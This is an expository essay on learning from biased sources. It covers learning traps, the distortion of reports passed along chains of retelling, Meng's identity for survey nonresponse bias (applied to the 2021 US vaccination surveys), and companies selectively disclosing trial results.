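A person can reliably use one source to learn another's slant only if she is right about the first source. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies a manager who predicts the productivity of a series of new employees. He is certain of the slants of some familiar sources, such as his own impressions, and uses them to learn the slants of unfamiliar ones, such as newly appointed raters. If he is right about the familiar sources, he learns every slant and his predictions are as good as the sources allow.

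Suppose instead that he thinks his impressions of minority employees are neutral, but they are half a standard deviation too low. Productivity has mean 0 and variance 1, and the random error in his impressions also has variance 1. His impressions average −0.5, which is inconsistent with his model. In the long run, he attributes half of the shortfall to the employees' productivity and half to error. When neutral raters give these employees an average of 0, he concludes that the raters favour them by 0.25 and corrects for it, so his predictions are 0.25 too low.

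They would be 0.25 too low if he relied on his impressions alone, and appointing a thousand neutral raters would not change that. He and colleagues prove this for any number of unfamiliar sources and any known correlation between their errors. The distortion depends only on the familiar sources he misjudges.

### Communities that never measure the slant

Even when a source that measures the slant is available, people may not use it. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, consider a sequence of researchers who all want to estimate an unknown quantity ω, such as the typical level of dopamine in patients with Parkinson's disease. Each makes one observation, chooses whichever kind reduces the present uncertainty about ω the most, and publishes the result. In one example they can choose among three sources:

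- 3ω + b + error
- b + error
- ω + error

Here b is an unknown slant that never changes, and the errors are independent with variance 1. Dividing the slanted source's result by 3 gives an estimate of ω with error variance (σ² + 1)/9, where σ² is the variance of b. The plain source, ω + error, has an error variance of 1, so it is better whenever σ² is above 8. Measuring b alone reveals nothing about ω, so when σ² is above 8 the first researcher chooses the plain source. This doesn't change what anyone knows about b, so every later researcher faces the same choice.

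The community would learn faster by alternating between the slanted source and measurements of b. Subtracting a measurement of b from the slanted source's signal gives 3ω plus an error of variance 2, so each pair of observations is worth 4.5 plain ones. The community therefore learns at less than half the speed it could. This trap slows learning, but the community still learns ω completely. Liang and Mu add that if the unknowns drift over time, slow learning causes a lasting loss.

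A single measurement of b would cut its variance below 1, and the next researcher would then prefer the slanted source. No researcher has a reason to make that measurement, because the benefit goes to others. Liang and Mu suggest that funding agencies could pay for such work, or that institutions could reward researchers for what they achieve over several papers.

The community in the example gets stuck because it can learn ω without ever learning b. Liang and Mu prove that a community always ends up learning as fast as possible if the smallest set of sources that reveals ω contains as many sources as there are unknowns, counting both ω and the slants. Learning ω then requires learning every slant, which leads researchers to the best sources.

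### When an added source does harm

A learner who understands her sources is never worse off for adding another, but one who misunderstands a source can be. If she first hears "no" from a laboratory that is right 90% of the time, she correctly puts the odds at 9 to 1 against yes. If she then adds 55 "yes" and 45 "no" reports from the slanted source and assumes that source is 75% accurate, she ends at 6,561 to 1 in favour of yes.

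An added source can also harm a learner who reads it correctly but misreads the others. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, gives an example with two assets. An investor learns the return of asset 1 from one source and the average return of both assets from another. She wrongly believes that asset 1's reported returns are higher than she could achieve herself, perhaps because of fees. Suppose both assets return 10% and she thinks reports exaggerate asset 1's return by a quarter.

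| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Her estimate from the two original sources | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Her estimate after a correct report of the sum | 7.9% | 11.7% | 19.6% |

A third source tells her the sum of the two returns, and she understands this source perfectly. Her estimate of the sum improves, but no pair of returns fits all three reports under her mistaken model. Her estimate for asset 2 was correct, and the best compromise raises it. It also slightly lowers her estimate for asset 1, which was already too low. Kornemann calls this "misinference substitution".

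An added source that the learner reads correctly always moves her estimate of whatever it measures toward the truth or leaves it unchanged. With only one unknown, there is nothing else to distort, so the added source cannot do harm. With two or more unknowns, such as a quantity and a source's slant, Kornemann proves that every possible added source is harmful under some misreading of the others, and the harm can be as large as one likes. The harm can occur even if the misreading is very slight, though the proof allows it to depend on which other sources she has.

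To be sure of helping such a learner, a provider of information needs to know how she interprets her other sources. Kornemann shows that knowing how those sources really work isn't enough, because for any set of true sources and any addition to them, some misreading leads to harm. A provider who knows her interpretation can always choose a combination of the unknowns that she estimates separately from everything else. Information about that combination corrects her error there without affecting her other estimates, whatever the other sources truly measure.

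## Reports passed along many chains of people

Each person who passes along a report can add their own slant. In the 2000s, television programmes and bestselling books repeated the tip that eating six small meals a day helps people lose weight. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025, *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*) think the tip came from either a 1967 book by a physician or a 1991 trial with seven participants. People who repeated it rarely mentioned its origin or the evidence for it.

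Suppose a learner hears about such a tip through many separate chains of retelling, each starting with someone who tested it. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that enough chains reveal the truth if she knows exactly how often people distort what they hear. If she is even slightly unsure how often they do, and the chains are long enough, no number of chains will reveal it.

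### What is left of a message after many retellings

In the model, the state is whether the tip works, and every message is either "yes" or "no". At each step, a message survives with probability p, and otherwise the chain delivers nothing. A surviving "yes" turns into a "no" with probability a, and a surviving "no" turns into a "yes" with probability b. Both mutation rates are below 1/2 and cover deliberate changes as well as misunderstandings. The chain length T is the number of steps, counting the source's own test of the tip as the first. Errors on different chains are independent given the state.

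The state's influence on the message shrinks by the same factor at every step. If a message has probability x of saying "yes" before a step, then after the step, provided it survives, the probability is

x(1 − a) + (1 − x)b = b + Mx, where M = 1 − a − b.

At the start, x is 1 if the tip works and 0 if it doesn't, so the gap between the two states is 1. Each step multiplies x by M and then adds b. Because b is the same in both states, the gap is simply multiplied by M. After T steps, the share of "yes" messages differs between the states by only M^T.

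After T steps, the share of "yes" reports is s + (1 − s)M^T if the tip works and s − sM^T if it doesn't, where s = b/(a + b). In both states, the share approaches s, where mutations in the two directions balance. A crowd of unnamed reviewers would produce the same shares if a fraction M^T of them told the truth and the rest said "yes" with probability s regardless of the facts. When both mutation rates are 0.1, M is 0.8, and the truthful fraction is 10.7% after 10 steps and 1.2% after 20.

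### How many chains are enough when the rates are known

If the learner knows a, b and p, the threshold for learning is

1/(p^T M^(2T)).

As T increases, her posterior for the true state tends to 1 if the number of chains grows faster than this, and to her prior if the number grows more slowly.

More chains than this are enough for the same reason as with unnamed reviews. If a share ε of the reviews is truthful, the truth stands out from chance variation once there are many more than 1/ε² reviews. Here ε is M^T, and only a fraction p^T of the chains deliver a message, so she needs many more than 1/(p^T M^(2T)) chains.

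To show that learning can fail, Jackson and colleagues use the KL divergence between the distributions of messages in the two states. One chain contributes a divergence of order p^T M^(2T), and the contributions of independent chains add up. If n falls far enough short of the threshold, the total tends to 0. Pinsker's inequality then implies that every event defined by the messages has nearly the same probability in both states, so no rule for interpreting the messages can do much better than ignoring them.

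The table assumes that both mutation rates are 0.1 and that no messages are lost.

| Chain length | Chance that a message is right | Threshold (order of magnitude) | Chains needed for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4% | 87 | about 460 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 7,500 | about 41,000 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 650,000 | about 3.5 million |

The threshold indicates roughly how many chains are needed. When chains have length 20, the majority of messages is wrong 46% of the time with 75 chains, about 16% with 7,500, and less than 0.1% with 75,000. If people pass on only 90% of the messages they hear, the threshold at length 20 rises to about 62,000 chains.

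The number of sources can also grow exponentially with distance. If everyone hears from k people on average, there are about k^T sources at distance T. The learner therefore finds the truth whenever k is above 1/(pM²), which is only 1.56 in the table's example. This result assumes that errors are independent across retellings, even when one person relays many messages.

### A small doubt about the rates

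Now suppose the learner isn't sure of the ratio of the two mutation rates, and therefore of s. Her density for s is continuous and positive over some range, which can be very narrow. Jackson and colleagues prove that as the chains get longer, her posterior tends to her prior, however fast the number of chains grows.

The reason is clearest when she has unlimited chains and knows M. She then learns the exact share of "yes" messages. This share implies one value of s if the tip works, and a value larger by M^T/(1 − M^T) if it doesn't. As with any source whose error rates are uncertain, her odds change only by the ratio of her densities at the two values. As T grows, the two values converge and the ratio tends to 1, except for values at the edge of her range, whose probability tends to 0. A limited number of chains is a garbling of the unlimited supply, so she cannot learn more from it.

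When a chain has length 30 and the chance that "yes" becomes "no" stays at 0.100, a tiny change in another rate matters more than whether the tip works.

| Chance that "no" becomes "yes" | Share of "yes" if the tip works | Share of "yes" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 50.06% | 49.94% |
| 0.101 | 50.31% | 50.19% |

Whether the tip is useful changes the share of "yes" messages by about 0.0012, while changing the rate from 0.100 to 0.101 changes it by about 0.0025. A useless tip at the higher rate therefore produces more "yes" messages than a useful tip at the lower rate. At a rate of about 0.1005, a useless tip would produce the same share as a useful tip at 0.100.

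Some internet chain letters travelled a median distance of more than a hundred links, according to research by David Liben-Nowell and Jon Kleinberg cited in *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018).

### How well anyone could know the rates

Research on retelling is far less precise than the learner would need. Jackson and colleagues mention a mutation rate of 11% from *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014), which tracked thousands of texts that Facebook users copied from one another. In one text about the cost of health care, 11% of copies introduced a change. But this figure counts every edit, including replacing "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", so it doesn't show how often the meaning was reversed.

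The direction of the errors may also depend on who retells the report. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, gave the first person in each of 15 chains articles about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. Up to ten people per chain then passed the information on in conversation. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Statements about harm survived better than reassuring ones. People who thought triclosan was riskier tended to shift the message further toward harm, although this correlation was weak (0.25). A listener at the end of a chain would have to know the views of everyone along it to predict the slant.

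Graeber and colleagues measured how much information is lost in a single retelling. Participants listened to spoken economic forecasts and passed them on in voice messages. Judging by listeners' beliefs, the retelling lost about 34% of the information about what a forecast predicted and 91% of the information about how reliable it was. If every retelling lost 34% of what remained, less than 2% of the information about the prediction would be left after ten retellings. In the triclosan chains, however, later retellings lost a smaller share of the content than the first two did.

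### Same prior, different distances

The harm from uncertain rates grows with distance, so people who start with the same beliefs can end up disagreeing. Suppose several people begin at even odds and know that the two mutation rates add up to 0.2. Their beliefs about each rate are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Both rates are in fact 0.1, the tip works, and each person has unlimited chains of a single length.

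| Distance from the sources | Change in s that would hide the state | Posterior that the tip works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 percentage points | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 3.6 percentage points | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.2 percentage points | 66% |
| 30 | 0.12 percentage points | 50.2% |

Everyone in the table uses Bayes' rule correctly, and more chains would not bring them closer together. Ann and Ben in the previous section disagreed because they had different beliefs about a source's accuracy, but here a difference in distance is enough to make people disagree. People in the middle can even be misled. If s were 49% instead of 50%, the person at distance 20 would end at 38%, although the tip works.

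A person at distance 30 who learned the posterior of someone at distance 10 could adopt it. Jackson and colleagues point out that any noise in that conversation can keep the two from agreeing. An earlier version of their paper, *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2023), presents such lasting disagreement as its main application, because standard models of learning in networks predict that people will eventually agree.

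### Short chains and known distances

For any fixed chain length, a learner with enough chains can still learn the truth if her uncertainty about the rates is small enough. Suppose she knows that M is 0.8 and that s is between 45% and 55%. At length 10, the share of "yes" messages is between 51% and 60% if the tip works and between 40% and 49% if it doesn't. These ranges don't overlap, so she learns the truth with enough chains. At length 20, the ranges overlap almost completely. To keep them apart, she would have to know s to within a range 1.2 percentage points wide.

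She can also compare chains of different known lengths, which Jackson and colleagues note would help her estimate the mutation rates. In their model, this comparison can reveal the state even if all she knows about the rates is that both are below 1/2. If the tip works, the share of "yes" messages starts at 1 and falls toward s as the chains get longer. If it doesn't work, the share starts at 0 and rises toward s. She therefore only needs to see whether the share falls or rises with chain length.

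When both rates are 0.1, she can do this with a 1% error using about 1,200 chains of length 10 and as many of length 20. Comparing lengths 20 and 21 would take about two million chains of each length and require the rates to be almost identical at every step. If the last person in the longer chains turned "no" into "yes" with probability 0.1025 instead of 0.1, the share would rise even though the tip works.

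Most people don't know how far a message has travelled. A companion paper, *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022), considers learners who believe whichever answer is more common in the messages they receive. In one of its examples, each step changes "no" to "yes" 10% of the time and "yes" to "no" 3% of the time. After eight or more steps, most messages about a useless tip are "yes, it works".

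The paper proposes that online platforms limit how many times a message can be forwarded or, if platforms cannot track this, how many recipients each person can forward it to. Either limit raises the share of messages that have passed through only a few people. WhatsApp, for instance, limited forwarding to five recipients. Such limits help people who cannot tell how many times a message has been relayed. Someone who knew this and the mutation rates would be better off receiving every message.

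### Counting the messages

So far, we have assumed that people are equally likely to pass on either message. If they prefer to pass on good news, the number of messages that arrive is itself a signal. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, researchers know that many others are studying a question but hear of few results. They can infer that most of the results were statistically insignificant, since people share those less often.

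Suppose people pass on 90% of "yes" messages and 60% of "no" messages, and both mutation rates are 0.1. Of 10,000 chains of length 30, about 44 deliver a message if the tip works and about 9 if it doesn't. A learner who knows the rates can then tell almost perfectly whether the tip works by counting the messages that arrive.

Whether a message survives stays informative however long the chain is, unlike the message's content. If the tip works, a chain is more likely to start with "yes" and therefore to get through its first few steps. Jackson and colleagues prove that, when the two mutation rates are equal, the ratio of the survival probability when the tip works to that when it doesn't converges to a value above 1 as the chain grows (4.8 in this example). In a long chain, a surviving "no" is therefore almost as good evidence that the tip works as a surviving "yes". They also prove that,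 when chains are very long, a Bayesian who uses both the number of surviving messages and their content needs a number of chains of the same order as someone who uses only the more informative of the two.

Counting messages fails when the learner is unsure how likely they are to survive. The state changes the expected number of messages by a factor of at most 4.8, but an error in a survival rate compounds at every step. If people passed on both kinds of message 5% less often than she thought, about 9 messages would also arrive from 10,000 chains of length 30 when the tip works. Uncertainty about mutation rates has the same effect over longer chains. At 100 steps, raising the chance that "yes" becomes "no" from 0.10 to 0.12 reduces the number of messages about as much as the tip being useless would.

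The learner also has to know how many chains began. Nine messages could mean that 10,000 chains began and the tip is useless, or that about 2,100 began and the tip works.

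## The vaccination surveys of 2021

Surveys can fail in the same way as the counted messages in the previous section. If people with one answer respond more often than people with the other, the result depends on willingness to respond as well as on the truth. Analysts rarely find out how large the error is, because they usually survey people about things that nobody has counted. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because state and local offices recorded the doses and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added them up.

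*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose. The comparison covered 9 January to 19 May 2021, and at the end of that period the largest survey was the furthest from the official figure.

### Three surveys and an official count

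Together with Facebook, the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey. Every day it invited a new random sample of active Facebook users through their news feeds. For the Household Pulse, the Census Bureau drew a random sample from the 81% of households on its master address list for which it had a mobile number or email address, and invited those sampled by text or email. The Axios–Ipsos poll used a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of US addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

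About half of the people invited to the Axios–Ipsos poll responded. The Household Pulse received about 75,000 responses from roughly a million invitations.

| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per wave | 1,000 per wave |
| Design effect | 1.4–1.5 | 4.4–4.8 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 95% margin of error, in points | ±0.2 | ±0.8 | ±3.3 |
| Overestimate in mid-May, in points | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |
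| The same if the official count is up to 5% out | 14 to 20 | 11 to 17 | 1 to 7 |
| Effective sample size in mid-May | at most 9 | at most 13 | about 140 |

The design effect is the factor by which unequal weights increase an estimate's variance. The margins of error are calculated from the sample sizes and design effects, assuming that half of adults are vaccinated. A survey's effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would typically be as far from the truth. The table's values for it are calculated from the mid-May errors. Bradley and colleagues put Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April, 99.99% smaller than its actual sample size. The Axios–Ipsos figure is only a rough guide, because chance strongly affects a single wave of 1,000 people.

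In January the errors were only a few percentage points. In the week to 20 March, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was 46% when the official rate was 35.2%, while the Axios–Ipsos estimate was about one point too high. The estimates from both large surveys then moved further from the official rate. Their margins of error almost never included that rate, whereas the Axios–Ipsos margin included it in 10 of 11 waves.

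An undercount by the CDC could not plausibly explain the gap. The official rate was near 60% in mid-May, so the CDC would have had to miss more than a fifth of vaccinated adults. Late reports had raised its initial figures by only 5% to 6%.

Part of the error came from who responded. Adults with no more than a high school education made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Delphi–Facebook sample, even after weighting, because the survey did not weight on education or race. At the vaccination rates that Household Pulse respondents reported, this imbalance would raise the estimate by about 3 points, but the error that month was about 11 points. The Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

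Smaller surveys were not always accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them missed the official rate.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of these, 29 differed significantly from the official rate, and 24 of those 29 were too high. The median error was 9.8 points. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the Facebook-based survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. A survey with a median of 2,700 responses overestimated it by 14 points.

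### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had already worked out what determines the size of such errors. He considers a population of N people, of whom n respond. For each person, Y is 1 if they are vaccinated and 0 if not, and R is 1 if they respond and 0 if not. The average of R over the population is the response fraction, f = n/N.

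The average answer among respondents equals the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R. The survey's error is therefore

avg(RY)/avg(R) − avg(Y) = [avg(RY) − avg(R) × avg(Y)]/avg(R) = Cov(R, Y)/f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. If ρ is the correlation between R and Y, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, then

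error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

This is pure algebra, so it holds however the respondents came to be in the sample. It assumes only that they answer truthfully.

The correlation ρ measures how strongly responding is associated with being vaccinated. In a simple random sample it differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.00006 for the 255 million adults in the United States. The second factor depends on the fraction of the population that responds. It is 0 if everyone responds and about 32 if 250,000 of 255 million do. The third factor, σ, measures how much people differ in vaccination status. It is 0.5 when half are vaccinated and 0 when all are, in which case a single respondent would give the correct rate.

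Suppose that half of adults are vaccinated, 250,000 respond and ρ is 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A simple random sample of m people typically misses by about σ/√m. Setting this equal to the survey's error gives

m = n/[(N − n)ρ²] = 250,000/(254,750,000 × 0.000025) = 39.

The 250,000 responses are therefore worth about as much as 39 randomly chosen ones. Like the effective number of correlated votes, this effective sample size can be tiny compared with the number of people asked, but it also depends on the size of the population. With the same ρ in a population of 2.55 million, 250,000 responses would be worth about 4,300 random ones. Meng calls the way this problem grows with population size the "Law of Large Populations".

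A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey, which means Trump voters were less likely to appear in it. The Delphi–Facebook error in mid-May implies a correlation of about 0.009 after weighting.

The number looks negligible partly because so few people respond. In the example, 114 of every 100,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 82 of every 100,000 unvaccinated adults. Both rates are low, but vaccinated adults are 38% more likely to respond.

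### Why more responses did not help

If vaccinated people remain 38% more likely to respond, about 58% of respondents will be vaccinated no matter how many invitations the organisers send.

| Responses | Average estimate | 95% margin, in points | Correlation ρ | Chance that the margin includes the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | ±9.7 | 0.0001 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 58% | ±3.1 | 0.0003 | Less than 0.1% |
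| 25,000 | 58% | ±0.6 | 0.0016 | Practically 0 |
| 250,000 | 58% | ±0.2 | 0.0050 | Practically 0 |

The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who say they are vaccinated and n is the number of respondents. It measures how much p would vary between samples of the same kind, and it shrinks as n grows. It doesn't account for differences between respondents and everyone else. Meng calls the result the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes the paradox to error bars that show only sampling error when they should show total error.

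The factor √((N − n)/n) in Meng's identity falls as n rises, so more responses would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same. But when the ratio between the two groups' response rates is fixed, ρ rises with the overall response rate and cancels the gain, as the table shows. The error would shrink substantially only if a large part of the population responded. Even if half of all US voters responded, about 115 million people, Meng calculates that a modest correlation of 0.05 would make their responses no more informative than 400 random ones.

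The responses alone cannot identify ρ, because everyone in the sample has responded. A result of 58% could mean that 58% of adults are vaccinated and everyone is equally likely to respond, or that 50% are vaccinated and vaccinated adults are 38% more likely to respond than unvaccinated adults. Each response is "vaccinated" with probability 0.58 in both cases, so further responses have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two explanations. The same problem prevents identification when a source has an unknown slant.

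The official count could settle the disagreement because it did not depend on who answered a survey. Analysts could subtract the true rate from a survey's estimate to get the error, then solve Meng's identity for ρ.

However, a benchmark for one question does not measure a survey's error on other questions. For example, there was no official count of people who were hesitant about vaccination. Bradley and colleagues argue that a large error on one question shows that a survey is unrepresentative, so its users need separate reasons to trust its other answers.

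The same problem arises in evaluations of AI systems when people grade only some of a system's responses and a model predicts the other grades. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to be graded. With 5% of responses graded, the correlation between a response's grade and whether it was sampled had a magnitude of 0.029. By Meng's formula, such a sample is at most as informative as about 63 randomly chosen grades. Adding the predictions does not remove the bias, because the grades used to correct them come from the same skewed sample.

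### Changes over time and comparisons between states

The Delphi team replied that Bradley and colleagues had judged its survey by the wrong standard. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said the team had built it to detect changes quickly and compare places. Tracking individual cities and counties required many responses, and the survey's users could tolerate an error that stayed roughly constant.

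A constant error cancels in such comparisons. If every estimate is 10 points too high, a rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 40% to 60%, and the ranking of states stays the same. But stable response behaviour need not produce a constant error. In an example from Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model, the population consists of two equal groups. People in one group are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond, and neither ratio changes. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true rate, so its error grows as the rate rises.

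| | True rate | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the campaign | 10% | 12% |
| Later | 60% | 72% |
| Rise in percentage points | 50 | 60 |
| Later rate divided by early rate | 6 | 6 |

The survey correctly measures the direction of change and the proportional growth, but it overstates the percentage-point rise by a fifth. The correlation ρ increases as more people get vaccinated, even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. Reinhart and Tibshirani conclude that a rising ρ does not show that a survey is getting worse, and Bradley and colleagues accept this.

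Comparing states also requires the multiplier to be about the same in each. Suppose the first group in another state is only twice as likely to respond, so the multiplier is 1.11. If 53% of that state's adults are vaccinated, the survey estimate will be 59%, while the estimate for a state with a true rate of 50% and the original multiplier of 1.2 will be 60%. The survey then ranks the two states in the wrong order. Similarly, if a single state's multiplier fell from 1.2 to 1.11 while its true rate rose from 50% to 53%, the survey would show a fall from 60% to 59%.

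The 2021 data support each side on a different point. The two large surveys' errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 and 14 points in May, so both overstated the increase in vaccination. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that for the first few months each state's estimates rose roughly in a straight line with its official rate, though the slopes differed between states. Their model predicts this pattern if response behaviour varies between states but is stable over time. The slopes flattened in April and May, which may mean that response behaviour had begun to change.

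Delphi–Facebook's ranking of states by vaccination rate moved much closer to the CDC's during the spring. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Bradley and colleagues report that it rose from 0.31 in late March to 0.78 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the March ranking was hard for any survey, because official rates in most states were still between 20% and 40%. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states as accurately as Delphi–Facebook did on 27 March, and between 15,000 and 20,000 to do so in the summer.

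The effective sample size of 10 therefore describes only how well the survey estimated the national rate. Even for ranking states, though, its 250,000 responses were only about as useful as 20,000 random ones, a loss of more than 90%. Neither survey dominates the other in Blackwell's sense. Axios–Ipsos estimated the national rate better, but it averaged only about 20 respondents per state, so it could hardly have ranked the states.

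Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity attributes every error to selection. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, and an interviewer questions a random sample but intimidates everyone in it into saying they are vaccinated. The error is 50 percentage points, although responding has almost no correlation with vaccination. Errors can also cancel out. If only vaccinated people respond and half of them misread the question and answer no, the estimate is 50%, which is correct by accident.

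Question wording may have affected the survey results in 2021. Delphi–Facebook and the Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and "Yes, I have received the vaccine" was one of the answers. Unvaccinated people may have found the Axios–Ipsos question easier to answer honestly. Without an experiment that gives both versions to similar people, researchers can use the official count to calculate the total error but cannot tell how much of it comes from selection.

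### Correcting large samples with outside data

Once the responses are in, ρ is the only one of the three factors an analyst can still influence, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes. The usual method is to give underrepresented groups more weight. This works only if people in the sample are as likely to be vaccinated as people outside it with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption stated in *Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025), which uses a census to adjust later surveys of childhood vaccination. The Household Pulse's error suggests that this assumption can fail badly.

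Researchers can also take ρ from an earlier survey whose error is known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The average correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0044 among all respondents, close to the −0.0045 that Meng had found for 2016. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. The 4,222 responses from Texas were about as informative as 19 random ones, and the 88 from Wyoming were about as informative as 17.

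Chooi put the average correlation from 2016 into Meng's identity and subtracted the implied error from each state's estimate. In Texas, correcting for a correlation of −0.0045 would add about 12 points to Trump's share. The correction used only information available before the election, and it reduced the root-mean-square error in his share across the states from 13 points to 5. Chooi warns that the correction worked well because the correlation had barely changed since 2016, and that it might do worse if the correlation shifted or the survey's organisers changed how they chose respondents.

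Analysts can also combine a survey with official totals for larger areas. Guan, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation*, did this with the Household Pulse to estimate state rates. Their method selects the population closest to the survey in KL divergence among those that match the official totals. For Covid vaccination, it reduced the average error in state estimates by 80% compared with the survey alone and by 50% compared with the totals alone. For enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, the reductions were 77% and 31%. For food assistance, the survey's average error was only about one point, and the method did not increase it.

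The method allows vaccination status to affect how likely people are to respond, but only in restricted ways. In a simple version, being vaccinated multiplies everyone's chance of responding by the same unknown factor. Suppose a survey finds vaccination rates of 60% and 80% in two states of equal size, and an official count puts the combined rate at 60%. Multiplying the odds of vaccination in both states by 0.63 lowers the estimates to about 48.5% and 71.5%, which average 60%. However, true rates of 55% and 65% would also match the official count, and the method would get them wrong if the effect of vaccination on response differed between the two states.

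## Evidence chosen by people with an interest in the answer

Unlike the vaccinated people who answered surveys more readily than others, a drug company that chooses which results to publish may be trying to mislead, and it can base its choices on what it knows about the drug. Suppose a company runs two trials each month and must show a regulator exactly one of them. Each trial succeeds or fails, independently of the others given the drug's quality. The regulator knows all this. The company cannot alter a result, but when one trial succeeds and the other fails, it can choose which to show.

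| | Bad drug, 40% | Good drug, 60% | Bad drug, 10% | Good drug, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials succeed | 16% | 36% | 1% | 81% |
| One succeeds, one fails | 48% | 48% | 18% | 18% |
| Both trials fail | 36% | 16% | 81% | 1% |
| Range of success rates the company can show | 16–64% | 36–84% | 1–19% | 81–99% |

The lowest rate in each range comes from showing a success only when both trials succeed, and the highest from showing one whenever at least one does. For the first pair of drugs, the ranges overlap between 36% and 64%, so the company can show successes half the time whichever drug it has. When one trial succeeds and the other fails, it shows the success 71% of the time if the drug is bad and 29% of the time if it is good. Reports are then equally likely to show a success whether the drug is good or bad, and the regulator learns nothing from any number of them. For the second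 pair, the ranges do not overlap, so she learns the truth.

If the company showed a success whenever it had one, she could still tell a good drug from a bad one, because she would see 84% successes from the good drug and 64% from the bad one. If she knows that the company selects this way, each report gives her an average of 0.099 nats of evidence when the drug is good and 0.118 when it is bad, compared with 0.081 in either case for a trial picked at random. A company with a good drug has to conceal some of its successes to hide the drug's quality.

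### The manipulation-proof law of large numbers

*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, sets out when such selection can prevent learning. In its model, an agent privately sees a new sample each period, drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the state. A fixed rule lists the reports the agent may make after each sample. In the trial example, the agent must report "success" after two successes and "failure" after two failures, and may report either after a mixed pair.

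In each state, the agent can produce a certain set of report distributions in one period. If no two states have a distribution in common, the learner's posterior converges to the truth. This result, the manipulation-proof law of large numbers, holds whatever the agent wants or knows, and even if the agent keeps changing policy in response to past events.

With two trials, let θ_G be the good drug's success rate and θ_B the bad drug's. The company can make the drugs look alike exactly when

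θ_G² ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_B)².

The left side of the condition is the lowest success rate the company can show for the good drug, and the right side is the highest it can show for the bad one. If the good drug succeeds as often as the bad one fails, the condition holds as long as the good drug's success rate is at most 1/√2, or about 70.7%. With more trials to choose from, the company can hide larger differences between the drugs. If it ran seven trials a month and showed one, it could make even drugs with success rates of 90% and 10% look alike, because the good drug would fail at least once in 52% of months.

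The main step of the proof is to separate the sets of report distributions that the agent can produce in different states. Each set is convex, because a mixture of two policies is also a policy, and closed, so a hyperplane can separate any two sets that do not overlap. The learner can then score each kind of report so that, whatever policy the agent uses, the expected score is above a cutoff by a fixed margin in one state and below it by a fixed margin in the other. Each new sample is independent of the past, so this holds in every period even if the agent adapts. By the law of large numbers, the average score eventually stays on the correct side of the cutoff.

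In the trial example, a success can score 1 and a failure 0, with a cutoff of one half. If one drug succeeds in 10% of trials and the other in 90%, a regulator who follows the majority of 11 monthly reports errs less than 1% of the time, whatever the company's policy is and even if she does not know it.

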